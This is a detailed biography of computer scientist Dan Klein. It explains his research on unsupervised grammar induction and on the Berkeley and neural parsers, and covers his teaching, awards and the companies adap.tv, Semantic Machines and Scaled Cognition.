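# Dan Klein's career in language research and AI companies

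## Education and Stanford doctorate: learning grammar without annotated examples

Dan Klein is an American computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the study of how computers can analyse and produce human language. He is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and the co-founder and chief technology officer of Scaled Cognition, which builds AI models for customer service. He has taught at Berkeley since 2004 and was a Technical Fellow at Microsoft from 2018 to 2022, according to his entry in The Org, a business directory. Scaled Cognition is his third company. AOL bought the first, the advertising firm adap.tv, and Microsoft bought the second, Semantic Machines, according to his HumanX conference biography. His honours include the Association for Computing Machinery's Grace Murray Hopper Award.

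Klein earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics, computer science and linguistics at Cornell in 1998. In 1999 he completed a master's in linguistics at Oxford, where he held a Marshall scholarship, a British government award for American graduates. He then did a doctorate in computer science at Stanford under Christopher Manning, whose own doctorate was in linguistics. Sources differ slightly on the date of Klein's PhD. CITRIS's *Daniel Klein*, a profile at a University of California research institute, gives 1999–2004 for his Stanford degrees, but Manning's *Christopher Manning and Ph.D. Students’ Dissertations* dates the thesis to March 2005, when Klein was already at Berkeley.

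Klein's thesis, *The Unsupervised Learning of Natural Language Structure*, addressed how software could learn grammar without annotated examples. In the abstract of a Princeton talk, *Unsupervised Learning of Natural Language Structure*, Klein (2004) pointed out that people acquire language mostly without labelled examples, while almost all language software depended on text that experts had labelled by hand. He attributed this dependence to repeated failures to make unsupervised learning work, and blamed those failures on how earlier researchers had represented grammar.

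### Parse trees, treebanks and the trouble with raw text

A parse tree is a diagram that groups the words of a sentence into nested phrases. In "Factory payrolls fell in September", an example that recurs in Klein's papers of this period, "factory payrolls" is a phrase, and so is "fell in September", which contains the smaller phrase "in September". "Fell in" is not a phrase. Linguists have tests for identifying phrases. For example, replacing "factory payrolls" with "three stocks" still gives a good sentence, and "factory payrolls" also appears as a unit in other sentences, such as "They cut factory payrolls by 10%".

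A treebank is a collection of sentences with parse trees drawn by human annotators. The Penn Treebank, the standard one for English, holds about a million words. Researchers can build a parser from a treebank largely by counting how the annotators combined smaller phrases into larger ones. But annotation takes time and expertise, and few languages had treebanks. Grammar induction is the attempt to learn a language's phrase or dependency structure from the sentences alone. Some researchers also wanted to use it to build better language models, which assign probabilities to sequences of words and can generate text from those probabilities.

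The usual tool was the probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), a set of rules for building phrases from smaller phrases, each rule with a probability. For example, one rule forms a sentence from a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and another forms a noun phrase from a determiner ("the", "a") and a noun. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of all the rules in it. In raw text the tree is a latent variable, a part of the model that is not observed, so the rule probabilities cannot be estimated by simply counting how often each rule is used.

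Expectation-maximisation (EM) is the standard way round this. It starts with a guess at the rule probabilities and alternates two steps. The expectation step uses the current probabilities to calculate how likely each possible tree is for each sentence. The maximisation step treats those likelihoods as fractional counts and re-estimates the rule probabilities from them. Each round makes the observed sentences at least as probable as before, and the process ends when their probability stops increasing.

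Researchers judge the resulting trees by comparing them with the annotators' trees in a treebank. Precision (P) is the share of the program's phrases that the annotators also marked, recall (R) is the share of the annotators' phrases that the program found, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P+R).

EM does not guarantee a good grammar. In the early 1990s, Glenn Carroll and Eugene Charniak ran it from 300 random starting points and got 300 different grammars, none of them nearly as good as one read off the treebank. In *Natural language grammar induction with a generative constituent-context model*, Klein and Manning (2005) traced part of the problem to the starting points. In "call the number", the right phrase is "the number". If a random initial grammar strongly favours "call the", switching to "the number" means lowering the probability of one rule while raising that of another.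 The intermediate grammars fit the data less well than either the old grammar or the new one. EM only accepts changes that improve the fit, so it stays with the old grammar.

*Natural Language Grammar Induction Using a Constituent-Context Model*, Klein and Manning's first paper on their own method, cited experiments in which EM started from linguistically correct trees and moved to grammars that made the text more probable but parsed it less accurately. A better search would therefore not have been enough. A PCFG treats the inside of a phrase as independent of its surroundings once the label is fixed. Maximising probability favours labels for which this assumption holds, but linguists did not define noun phrases and verb phrases to satisfy it.

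Carroll and Charniak's grammar was also too coarse. It had one symbol per word class, so a verb, a verb phrase and a whole sentence all carried the same label. When Klein and Manning estimated that kind of grammar directly from the correct trees in a treebank, it reached an F1 of only 53.5, below the 60.0 scored by simply joining each word with everything after it.

### The constituent-context model

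Klein and Manning dropped the grammar and modeled the phrases directly. They used an idea that goes back to the linguist Zellig Harris, that items occurring in the same surroundings tend to be of the same kind. Researchers had already used it successfully to sort words into classes. Extending it to sequences of words is difficult because phrases are hard to tell from non-phrases, even though noun phrases are fairly easy to tell from verb phrases. The sequence of classes in "the man in the moon" is nearly always a noun phrase when it is a phrase at all, but Klein and Manning found that it is a phrase only 66% of the time. In "we sent a man to the moon," the same sequence ("a man to the moon") spans two phrases.

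The constituent-context model covers every span of a sentence, meaning every stretch of adjacent words, whether or not it is a phrase. ("Constituent" is the linguists' word for a phrase in this sense.) A bracketing B marks each span from position i to position j as a phrase or a non-phrase. Given that mark, the model generates two things independently: the span's contents, and its context, which is the pair of items immediately to its left and right. For a sentence S:

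P(S, B) = P(B) × ∏ P(contents of span ij | B_ij) × P(context of span ij | B_ij)

The product runs over all spans. P(B) is the same for every bracketing that forms a binary tree (each phrase splits into exactly two parts) and zero for all others. The method depends heavily on this restriction. Two spans that overlap without one containing the other cannot both be phrases, so evidence for one is evidence against the other. Without the restriction, the method would be ordinary clustering, and most of the clusters would be useless because most spans are not phrases.

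"Factory payrolls fell in September" has five words, and 14 binary trees are possible. The input consists of word classes, so the program receives noun, plural noun, past-tense verb, preposition, noun. Some of its spans look like this:

| Span | Contents | Context | Phrase in the correct tree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| factory payrolls | noun, plural noun | sentence start – verb | yes |
| fell in September | verb, preposition, noun | plural noun – sentence end | yes |
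| in September | preposition, noun | verb – sentence end | yes |
| fell in | verb, preposition | plural noun – noun | no |
| payrolls fell | plural noun, verb | noun – preposition | no |

A rival to the correct tree groups "fell in" first and adds "September" afterwards. The two trees agree about every span except "in September" and "fell in", so the rest of the product cancels when they are compared. The odds then depend only on how much more common the contents and context of each of these two spans are among phrases than among non-phrases. In an invented example, the contents "preposition, noun" are 4 times as common among phrases and the context "verb – sentence end" is 3 times as common, while the contents "verb, preposition" and the context "plural noun – noun" are each half as common. The odds in favour of the correct tree are then (4 × 3) / (½ × ½), or 48 to 1. If these were the only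 two candidates, the expectation step would give the correct tree a weight of about 0.98. The maximisation step would then add 0.98 to the count of "preposition, noun" as a phrase and 0.02 to its count as a non-phrase, and the next round would start from the new totals.

The first reliable evidence comes from short units. A single word always counts as a phrase, so a sentence like "She fell" shows that the slot between the start of a sentence and a verb holds phrases. "Factory payrolls" appears in the same slot, which raises the probability that it is a phrase, and also raises the probability for other sequences of a noun followed by a plural noun.

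The results still depended on the starting conditions, which Klein and Manning set by guessing the trees rather than the probabilities. They first treated all binary trees as equally likely. This favoured balanced trees, because there are more of them, and led the program to group subjects with verbs. They then switched to a process that splits the sentence at a random point and splits each side again, which made lopsided trees more likely and eliminated the subject-verb groups.

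The test data were the 7,422 sentences in the Penn Treebank's *Wall Street Journal* text that have at most ten words once punctuation is gone. Klein and Manning (2002), in *A Generative Constituent-Context Model for Improved Grammar Induction*, reported an F1 of 71.1 for the version described here, and the 2005 article sets out the full comparison:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Always branch left | 22.2 |
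| Random binary trees | 30.0 |
| Carroll and Charniak's type of grammar, trained with EM | 48.2 |
| Always branch right | 60.0 |
| Constituent-context model | 71.1 |
| PCFG trained on treebank trees | 82.1 |
| Best possible score for binary trees | 87.7 |

Always branching right is a strong baseline because English mostly branches right, but whoever writes that rule has to know this beforehand. The highest possible score is below 100 because the annotators often left phrases flat, with three or more parts, and a binary tree must add brackets that then count as errors. Some of the model's "mistakes" are extra brackets of this kind, such as those grouping an adjective with its noun inside a longer noun phrase, as most linguists would. The model also made real mistakes. It tended to attach a preposition to the verb before it, which is the "fell in" error, and it divided long strings of nouns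 in the wrong places.

A model with no grammar in it did better than a grammar because, Klein and Manning argued in *Corpus-Based Induction of Syntactic Structure*, it captures nesting without trying to capture recursion. A recursive grammar needs intermediate symbols whose usefulness shows only indirectly, once the rest of the grammar is in place, which it isn't early in training.

### Dependencies, valence and the combined model

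A sentence can also be described by a dependency structure, in which each word except one depends on another word, its head. In the example sentence, "payrolls" and "in" depend on "fell", which heads the sentence, while "factory" depends on "payrolls" and "September" on "in". Earlier programs linked words that often occur together, which picks up topic as readily as grammar. Manning illustrated the problem in *Unsupervised Learning of Syntactic Structure*, a 2010 lecture that borrows some of Klein's slides, with "a new year begins in new york", where the strong associations cross the sentence and have nothing to do with its syntax. One such system got 39.7% of links right, compared with 41.7% for random linking.

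Klein and Manning's dependency model with valence works on word classes and adds a stopping decision. Valence is the number of dependents that a word takes. For each head the model generates dependents on the right until it generates a stop, and then does the same on the left. Every step has two factors:

- the probability of stopping or going on, given the head, the side, and whether the head already has a dependent on that side;
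- if it goes on, the probability of the particular dependent, given the head and the side.

For "fell", the model continues to the right, adds a preposition, and stops, then continues to the left, adds a plural noun, and stops. Earlier models lacked the condition about existing dependents. In "stock prices fell", little prevents a model without this condition from attaching both nouns to the verb. With it, EM can learn that a verb with nothing on its left usually takes a dependent there, and that a verb with one noun there usually takes no more.

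On the ten-word sentences, the model got 62.7% of links right, ignoring their direction, compared with 55.9% for simply linking each word to its neighbour. Its links often differed from the reference links in which word headed a phrase like "the company". The model made "the" the head, a choice some linguists defend. Versions that used actual words instead of word classes did worse, because they had far too many probabilities to estimate from so little text.

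The constituent-context model is better at finding phrases and the dependency model is better at finding links between words, so Klein and Manning combined them. They scored each candidate tree by multiplying its probabilities under the two models, which means a tree has to do reasonably well on both to score highly. A single expectation step sums over all the trees using this product, and both models then update from the same fractional counts.

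They presented the combined model at the 2004 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main conference. For English, Manning gives its recall of phrases as 88.0%, up from 81.0% for the constituent-context model alone. Random trees reach 39.4%, and a PCFG trained on the treebank reaches 92.8%. Recall overstates the accuracy of binary trees because they contain more brackets than the annotators' trees. An earlier symposium version of the paper reported a smaller but still clear gain in F1, from 71.9 for the constituent-context model to 75.4 for the combined model, with a ceiling of 88.1. The lecture also gives scores for German (2,175 sentences), where the combined model reaches 89.7 and random trees 49.6, and for Chinese (2,473 sentences), where they reach 46.7 and 35.5.

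The Chinese result is weak, probably because Chinese has few of the small grammatical words, such as "the" and "of" in English, that the constituent-context model is good at using as cues. Klein and Manning noted this scarcity. They had also blamed the tiny sample of 443 sentences in their earlier test, but five times as much data did not solve the problem.

Two other limits apply to all these scores. Ten words is short for a newspaper sentence, and the number of possible trees grows very quickly with length. In the main experiments, the word classes also came from the treebank's annotators, so the input was not really raw text. An annotator can tell some of those classes apart only by understanding the syntax. When Klein and Manning replaced them with classes that a program had found by clustering, the constituent-context model fell from 71.1 to 63.2, just above the right-branching rule.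 The combined model fell less, to 72.9.

The work interested linguists because it bears on how much of grammar is innate. Noam Chomsky had argued that much of it must be, because the sentences children hear contain too little information to fix a grammar. This view is often supported with a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold, which shows that a learner who sees only correct sentences cannot identify an arbitrary context-free grammar, however many sentences arrive. James Horning later showed that this limit does not apply to probabilistic grammars, because a learner can treat the steady absence of a construction as evidence against it, but his proof offered no practical procedure. Klein and Manning produced practical programs and took the programs' success to weaken the argument for innateness, though they did not claim that children learn in this way. That seems about right, since the results show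 that a good deal of phrase structure can be learned from distributional evidence alone. They do not settle how much a child needs to have built in, and children can also use what they see around them when they hear a sentence.

Later researchers built directly on these models, and by 2010 several groups had improved the results on longer sentences. *Unsupervised partial parsing*, a 2011 thesis, reported state-of-the-art parse trees for English, German and Chinese using a simpler method that finds small phrases first and then groups them into larger ones. Klein returned to the problem in 2024 as co-author of a paper on whether adding visual information to text improves grammar induction.

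### Accurate Unlexicalized Parsing

While working on his thesis, Klein also built supervised parsers and reached a similar conclusion about representation. *Accurate Unlexicalized Parsing* (Klein and Manning, 2003) won the best paper award at that year's ACL conference.

Most researchers then believed that an accurate parser had to be lexicalized, meaning that its grammar labels every phrase with that phrase's most important word. Such a grammar can record that "stocks" is a likely subject for "fell", but a million words of training text contain very few examples of any particular word pair. Klein and Manning observed that even in a treebank of *Wall Street Journal* text, "stocks stabilized" occurs once and "stocks skyrocketed" never. Daniel Gildea had already found in 2001 that removing the word-pair statistics from a good parser lowered its score by at most half a point.

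Klein and Manning returned to the plain treebank PCFG and looked for flaws in its categories. A noun phrase that serves as a subject is 8.7 times as likely to be a bare pronoun as one that serves as an object, but the treebank labels both NP, so the grammar averages over two quite different groups. Splitting the label fixes this. A noun phrase directly under a sentence becomes NP^S, one directly under a verb phrase becomes NP^VP, and each gets its own rule probabilities. Mark Johnson had shown in 1998 that marking parents this way helps a great deal. Klein and Manning made further splits by hand, checking each on a small set of 393 sentences.

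One of their examples is "to see if advertising works". The treebank gives "if" the same tag as prepositions such as "in" and "of", which usually come before noun phrases. The basic grammar therefore parses "advertising works" as a noun phrase, like "steel works". When "if" has a different tag from true prepositions, the grammar can represent the fact that "if" introduces a clause, and it parses "works" as a verb.

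The grammar improved through a series of changes, none decisive on its own. On the development sentences, the initial grammar scored an F1 of 72.6. Marking each phrase with its parent category and keeping less context within long rules raised the score to 77.8. Marking word tags with their parents helped raise it above 80, and separating verb phrases by the form of their main verb added 2.7 points late in the process. The final grammar reached 87.0. On the standard test set, it scored 86.3 for sentences of up to 40 words and 85.7 when longer sentences were included.

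That was enough to beat the lexicalized parsers that David Magerman and Michael Collins had published in 1995 and 1996, though not Collins's 1999 parser, which scored between 88 and 89. The small gap was surprising because researchers had credited word statistics with most of the progress since the early 1990s, and this grammar recovered most of that gain without statistics on content words. It did distinguish some function words, such as forms of "be" and "have", which linguists have long treated as part of the grammar. The parser was also smaller, and simpler to run and inspect.

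Klein and Manning wrote that some ambiguities can't be resolved without information about specific words, and that the best parser would use both kinds of information. Their method had an obvious drawback, since each split depended on a linguist noticing what the grammar was getting wrong. Klein's group at Berkeley later automated the splitting.

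## Berkeley: the research group, its systems, students and awards

Klein joined the Berkeley faculty in 2004 and is now a professor of computer science there. *Coarse-to-Fine Natural Language Processing* (Petrov, 2009), a doctoral thesis that Klein supervised, lists the Berkeley NLP Group's first four members as Aria Haghighi, John DeNero, Percy Liang and Alexandre Bouchard-Côté. CITRIS lists the group's subjects as parsing, machine translation, information extraction and unsupervised learning. In recent years the group has worked mostly on large language models.

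Much of the early work relied on latent variables, as Klein's own thesis had. In 2008, Klein described three such systems in *Unsupervised Learning for Natural Language Processing*. One was the parser discussed below. Another worked out which expressions in a document refer to the same person or thing. It used no labelled examples, but did about as well as the best supervised systems. The third built bilingual word lists from texts that were not translations of each other.

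### The Berkeley parser

The parser grew out of a class project by Slav Petrov, then a computer vision student, with Leon Barrett and Romain Thibaux. In *Accurate Unlexicalized Parsing*, Klein and Manning had split the treebank's categories by hand. Petrov, Barrett and colleagues (2006), in *Learning Accurate, Compact, and Interpretable Tree Annotation*, left that job to EM. The annotators' trees stay fixed, so the only latent variable is a finer label on each phrase and word. Training goes like this:

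1. Start with the treebank's own categories. There are 98 symbols: 45 word classes, 27 phrase categories and 26 helper symbols that break long rules into rules with two parts.
2. Split every category in two, so that NP becomes NP-1 and NP-2. Both halves inherit the old rule probabilities, plus about 1% of random noise. Without the noise the halves would be identical and EM could never separate them.
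3. Refit the grammar with EM, which here infers the subcategories in each training tree instead of the tree itself.
4. Merge the half of the new splits that help least.
5. Smooth the result by moving each rule probability 1% of the way towards the average for its parent category, which steadies the estimates for rare subcategories.
6. Go back to step 2. On English, accuracy levels off after six rounds, which took about a day.

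Step 4 is the unusual part. Splitting everything and then estimating how much each merger would hurt the grammar avoids two problems with testing each split alone. Testing them alone would need a separate training run for every candidate. It would also miss splits that only help in combination, because several categories may need to split before a piece of information can pass up the tree.

The estimate uses two quantities at each point in a training tree. The inside probability of a subcategory is the probability that it produces the words below it. The outside probability covers the rest of the sentence, with that subcategory in that position. Multiplying the two for each subcategory and adding the products gives the probability of the sentence and its tree. If A₁ and A₂ merge into A, and p₁ and p₂ are their relative frequencies, then:

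inside(A) = p₁ × inside(A₁) + p₂ × inside(A₂)

outside(A) = outside(A₁) + outside(A₂)

For each place where the category occurs, the program calculates the ratio between the tree's probability before and after the merger, then multiplies these ratios together. Some splits are worthless, such as splitting the comma category. Both halves produce a comma with the same probability, so merging them does not change the tree's probability.

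In an invented example with noun phrases, by contrast, NP-1 is a bare pronoun 20% of the time and NP-2 only 2%, and the two are equally common overall. For the subject "She", the rest of the sentence makes NP-1 nine times as likely as NP-2. Up to a constant, the tree's probability is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.182 with the split and 0.11 without it. Merging would make this tree 40% less probable, so the split is likely to be kept. After six rounds, the English grammar had 1,043 subcategories. Without merging, it would have had 6,273 and been no more accurate.

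The determiner category shows what the program finds. These are the most probable words in each subcategory:

| Stage | Determiner subcategories |
|---|---|
| Treebank category | the, a, The |
| After one split | (that, this, some) and (the, a, The) |
| After two splits | (this, that, That), (some, all, those), (the, The, a) and (a, the, an) |

The first split separated demonstratives and quantity words from articles, and the second separated "the" from "a". Klein and Manning had made the demonstrative split by hand but not the others. The program also separated words like "if" from true prepositions, the distinction the hand-built parser needed for "to see if advertising works". It divided pronouns roughly into "he", "him" and sentence-initial "He", and proper nouns into 16 groups, including months, first names, surnames and company endings such as "Inc."

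Phrase categories are harder to interpret. Petrov found that possessive noun phrases split into those whose owner is a person or country and those whose owner is an organisation. The split seems to reflect both meaning and grammar, since phrases in the first group are more often the subject of a sentence and those in the second are more often the object.

Takuya Matsuzaki and colleagues had already learned subcategories automatically in 2005. They split every category into the same number of subcategories. With 16 per category, their grammar matched Klein and Manning's hand-built one, but splitting further would have made it unmanageably large. Gradual splitting also finds better probabilities. With 16 subcategories per category and no merging, it scored an F1 of 88.4 on development sentences, against 87.3 for splitting all at once.

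The Berkeley parser reached a precision of 90.2 and a recall of 90.1 on sentences of all lengths in the standard English test set. The hand-built grammar had scored an F1 of 85.7. The new parser also narrowly beat the best lexicalized parser that Petrov compared it with, but systems that re-ranked another parser's candidate trees scored higher.

The advantage was larger in other languages, where nobody had spent years adjusting parsers by hand. Petrov used the same settings for all of them. The F1 scores below, calculated from his precision and recall figures where he gave those, are for sentences of up to 40 words:

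| Language | Earlier parser | Berkeley parser |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90.2 | 90.7 |
| Arabic | 75.7 | 78.5 |
| Chinese | 81.2 | 86.3 |
| French | 79.1 | 81.0 |
| German | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Italian | 74.2 | 79.1 |

The parser still did much better on English than on the other languages. The size of the English treebank, about twice that of the others, can't be the whole explanation, because the parser scored almost 85 when trained on only a tenth of the English data. Petrov suspected that differences between the languages and between annotation schemes contributed. He also saw signs of overfitting to newspaper text. On the more varied Brown corpus, accuracy began to fall after the fifth round of splitting, while it was still rising on the *Wall Street Journal*.

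Other groups quickly adopted the parser. ACM (2007) noted that the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute was using it in a leading machine translation system, and researchers elsewhere adapted it for French and Chinese.

### Coarse-to-fine search

Splitting made the grammar accurate but very slow to parse with. The final English grammar had 531,200 rules, and trying all of them on every span of a sentence took about a minute. In *Improved Inference for Unlexicalized Parsing* (2007), Petrov and Klein cut this to under a second by parsing each sentence several times, with a more detailed grammar each time.

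The first pass uses a grammar that lumps all phrase categories together. It gives every span a probability of being a phrase, and the parser discards those below a threshold. The next pass uses the ordinary treebank categories, but only on the spans that remain. If "noun phrase" is very unlikely for a span, the parser rules out that category there, and later passes skip all its subcategories for that span. Each further pass works the same way with finer categories.

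In "They solved the problem with statistics", even a crude grammar can resolve most of the structure. The hard question is whether "with statistics" modifies "solved" or "the problem". Ideally, the early passes keep both options and settle everything else, so the full grammar only has to choose between them.

Petrov and Klein derived the grammars for the intermediate passes from the final grammar. They didn't use the grammars saved from each round of training because the meaning of a subcategory drifts as training goes on, so an early grammar may be a poor guide to which parses the final one makes most probable. They calculated each rule's expected count across all the trees the final grammar could generate, then added up the counts of rules that become identical in the coarser categories. The probability of a coarse rule A → B C is its expected count divided by the expected count of A. The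 parser does this calculation once, at startup, in a few seconds.

They timed the parser on 1,578 development sentences of up to 40 words:

| Search method | Time | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full grammar, no pruning | 1,612 minutes | 91.2 |
| One pruning pass with the treebank categories | 111 minutes | 91.2 |
| Coarse-to-fine | 20 minutes | 91.2 |
| Coarse-to-fine with heavier pruning | 11 minutes | 91.1 |

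Petrov later reported in his thesis that the version with no loss took 15 minutes, or roughly 0.6 seconds per sentence. Eugene Charniak and Mark Johnson's parser, a strong lexicalized system, took 19 minutes on the same machine and scored 90.7. Petrov and Klein used held-out sentences to set each threshold as high as they could without losing the tree that the full grammar would have chosen.

The F1 of 91.2 also depends on how the parser chooses a tree. The same tree can arise in many ways that differ only in their subcategories, so its probability is spread over all of them. Choosing the single most probable combination of tree and subcategories gave an F1 of 89.5. Petrov and Klein added up the probability of each rule over all its subcategories and chose the tree with the highest product of these sums. This raised the F1 by 1.7 points, about as much as the last two rounds of splitting did.

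The group applied the idea to translation, where the difficulty is the number of possible words. Petrov's program first translated into a simplified version of the target language, which used a few word clusters instead of the full vocabulary, and then used the result to rule out unlikely words. It was about 50 times faster at the same quality.

### The neural parser

By 2018 neural networks had overtaken parsers of this kind. Kitaev and Klein (2018), in *Constituency Parsing with a Self-Attentive Encoder*, described a parser with no grammar rules, and therefore no categories to split. A network assigns a score s(i, j, l) to the idea that the words from position i to position j form a phrase with label l. The score of a tree T is just the sum over its phrases:

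s(T) = Σ s(i, j, l)

A standard search algorithm then finds the highest-scoring tree. During training, the correct tree has to score higher than every other tree by a margin that grows with the number of wrong phrases in the other tree. Mitchell Stern and others in Klein's group had developed this scoring method in 2017. It includes no rule that a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. The network has to account for such regularities when it scores each span, so it needs a good representation of the whole sentence.

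Most parsers at the time got that representation from a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary. Nikita Kitaev and Klein replaced it with self-attention, the mechanism of the transformer networks that now underlie large language models. Each word has a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. The weight of word j in updating word i is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), where d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The network then updates word i with the weighted average of the values, so information can pass directly between distant words. It does this eight times in parallel in each of eight layers.

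This swap alone raised F1 on development sentences from 92.24 to 92.67. A word can attend to another because of what that word is or where it is in the sentence, and Kitaev and Klein found that a version trained to use position alone scored only 0.27 points lower. They suspected that mixing content and position in one vector made the model rely too little on content. Keeping the two separate throughout the network raised the score to 93.15, with about half as many parameters.

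They also tested how much the parser relies on distant words. When they stopped words from attending to anything more than ten positions away, F1 fell from 93.15 to 89.83. It recovered to 92.20 when they exempted the tokens at the two ends of the sentence, which suggests that the network was using those positions to pool information about the whole sentence. They imposed the limits only after training, so the drop may partly reflect conditions the network wasn't trained for.

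The new parser didn't need a separate program to tag word classes either. Information from the beginnings and endings of words worked better than an external tagger's output. On the English test set, the parser scored 93.55 with treebank data alone and 95.13 with word representations from a network pre-trained on a lot of unannotated text. It beat the best published results in eight of nine other languages. *Multilingual Constituency Parsing with Self-Attention and Pre-Training*, a follow-up by Kitaev, Cao and Klein (2019), raised the English score to 95.8 and set records in 11 languages.

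Pre-training on raw text improved a parser that already had a full treebank to train on, which is notable because Klein's thesis was about getting grammar out of raw text. The annotated trees were still necessary because they defined the phrases the parser had to find.

### Reconstructing ancient languages

The group also used latent variables to study the history of languages. In *Automated reconstruction of ancient languages using probabilistic models of sound change*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2013, Bouchard-Côté, David Hall, Thomas Griffiths and Klein reconstructed words of extinct languages from their modern descendants. They used data from 637 languages in the Austronesian family, which stretches from Madagascar to Hawaii and Easter Island.

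Historical linguists reconstruct ancestral words by looking for regular sound changes. "Three" is *tolu* in Samoan and *kolu* in Hawaiian, and "eye" is *mata* in Samoan and *maka* in Hawaiian. The same correspondence appears in many other words, which suggests an ancestral *t* that became *k* in Hawaiian. The computer model treats the ancestral words as latent variables on a family tree of the languages. Along each branch, sounds can change, disappear or appear, with probabilities that depend on the neighbouring sounds and on the branch. The program alternates between inferring the ancestral words and re-estimating the change probabilities, much as EM does in grammar induction.

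More than 85% of the reconstructions came within one character of those an Austronesian specialist had made by hand. That is close agreement, but one character is a quarter of a four-letter word, and the specialist's forms are also inferences, since nobody wrote the ancestral language down. The main benefit is scale, because having so many languages in one model let the researchers test an old hypothesis that languages tend to preserve the sounds that distinguish many words from each other. They found evidence for it.

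### Recent work on language models

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), Gupta, Corona and colleagues tested whether language models revise their expectations correctly when they see evidence. They showed models sequences of flips from a biased coin and compared the predictions with Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to combine a prior expectation with new data. Suppose a model starts out expecting 70% heads, with confidence equivalent to having seen ten flips. If the coin actually lands heads 30% of the time, the correct estimate is 50% after ten typical flips, because (7 + 3) / 20 = 0.5, and about 34% after a hundred.

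The models often started with a bias of this kind, which caused most of their errors, but they then updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires. For this task at least, showing a model example flips worked better than stating the coin's bias in the prompt. Coin flips are a very simple case, and the result may not apply to evidence that a model has to interpret.

Another 2025 paper, *Balancing Quality and Variation* by Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, tested the filters that researchers usually use to discard unreliable annotators, the people who label training data. One common sign of unreliability is disagreement with everyone else, but on subjective questions, such as whether a remark is offensive, discarding those who disagree can remove honest minority opinions. The paper found that standard filters often did this. Once more than about 5% of annotators were removed, every method tested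 moved the average label further from its true value. Most simulated spammers were indistinguishable from real annotators, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time, whereas the filters are designed for spammers who answer at random.

### Students and teaching

Petrov joined Google after finishing his thesis. Liang, whom Klein advised jointly with the Berkeley statistician and computer scientist Michael Jordan, went to Stanford. NSF's *Percy Liang* records a 2016 honour for his work there on machine learning and semantic parsing, which translates sentences into a form a computer can act on. As students, Liang and Petrov had worked with Jordan and Klein on an alternative to the Berkeley parser's splitting and merging, a model in which the number of subcategories grows with the data. It produced smaller grammars when training data were scarce but was less accurate with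 the full treebank.

Klein has also taught CS188, Berkeley's introductory course on artificial intelligence. He and DeNero wrote programming projects for it based on the video game Pac-Man. Students write code that finds a path through the maze, plans against the ghosts, learns to play by trial and error, and tracks invisible ghosts from noisy distance readings. Instructors at many other universities have adopted the projects. Klein and Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley roboticist, also taught an online version of the course on edX from 2012. Klein won a departmental prize for undergraduate teaching in 2009 and Berkeley's Distinguished Teaching Award in 2010.

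Klein and a team of students also built the Berkeley Overmind, a program to play the strategy game *StarCraft*. It won the 2010 competition at AIIDE, a conference on AI in games.

### Awards

Klein's best-known honour is the Grace Murray Hopper Award, which ACM gives each year to a young computer professional for a single recent contribution. A booklet from ACM (2024) lists him as the 2006 winner. The year is sometimes given as 2007 because ACM announced the award that March and presented it, with a $15,000 prize, in June.

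ACM honoured Klein for the first machine learning system that could infer a high-quality grammar from text without human annotation. That description is slightly generous, since the models did best with word classes that annotators had assigned. By then he had also won three early-career awards: the National Science Foundation's CAREER award and fellowships from Microsoft and the Sloan Foundation.

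## Three companies: adap.tv, Semantic Machines and Scaled Cognition

Klein has helped to start three companies while teaching at Berkeley. Adap.tv sold technology for online video advertising. When it launched in 2007, its software used speech and text recognition to work out what a video was about, then placed a small, related advertisement over part of the picture. A video about Italy, for example, might carry an Amazon offer for travel books. By 2013 adap.tv ran a platform for trading video advertising automatically. HumanX calls Klein a co-founder, but early coverage credited others. TVWeek's *Digital Dealmakers* (2007) named only Amir Ashkenazi, the chief executive, and Globes' *Online video ad co adap.TV raises $10m* (2007) named Ashkenazi and Teg Grenager, the chief technology officer. Globes' *AOL acquires Adap.tv for $405m* (2013) names Klein as a founder alongside them, and Humantic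 AI, which compiles career profiles, lists him as co-founder and chief scientist from November 2006. He probably was a co-founder, though not one of the company's public faces. AOL bought adap.tv in 2013 for $322 million in cash and $83 million in shares, its largest purchase since Tim Armstrong became chief executive in 2009.

### Semantic Machines

Semantic Machines was much closer to Klein's research. It built software that let people do tasks, such as making an appointment, by talking to it. According to Humantic AI, Klein started there in November 2014 as co-founder, chief scientist and vice president of research. The chief executive was Dan Roth, an entrepreneur who shares his name with a well-known professor of natural language processing. Roth and Damon Pender, the chief financial officer, had sold an earlier speech company to Nuance for $300 million, according to *Microsoft Acquires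 Semantic Machines to Make Speech Engines More Conversational*, a trade report from the time of the sale. Klein's former student Percy Liang was lead scientist. Meyer (2018) reported in *Microsoft Just Bought a Hot AI Startup That Could Help Its Bots* that the chief technology officer was Larry Gillick, formerly the chief speech scientist for Apple's Siri.

Semantic Machines had raised $20.9 million by May 2018, when Microsoft bought it for an undisclosed price. Microsoft said that most digital assistants of the day could respond to simple commands but couldn't carry on a conversation. It planned to build a conversational AI centre in Berkeley around the new team. Microsoft mentioned its assistant Cortana and its chatbot XiaoIce in the announcement, but did not commit to putting the technology in any particular product. Klein stayed as a Technical Fellow until November 2022, and Roth became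 corporate vice president for conversational AI.

### Dialogue as a growing program

Many assistants at the time worked by filling in a form. To book a restaurant, the program collected a date, a time and the number of people, and a script determined the next question. Such systems are easy to train but hard to extend to requests their designers didn't foresee. A neural network trained on whole conversations is more flexible, but it often fails to learn what to keep track of.

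*Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis* (Bufe, Burkett and colleagues, 2020) describes the Semantic Machines team's alternative. Klein, Liang and Roth were among the paper's more than forty authors. A neural network translates each request into a short program, and ordinary software runs it. Every function in the program becomes a node in a graph, and links carry each result to the function that uses it. The graph grows throughout the conversation and serves as the assistant's memory.

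In one of the paper's examples, a user asks when the next retreat is. The network writes:

`start(findEvent(EventSpec(name='retreat', start=after(now()))))`

The program runs from the inside out. It takes the current time, describes an event called "retreat" that starts after that time, searches the calendar for a match, and returns the event's start time, 9 am on April 27.

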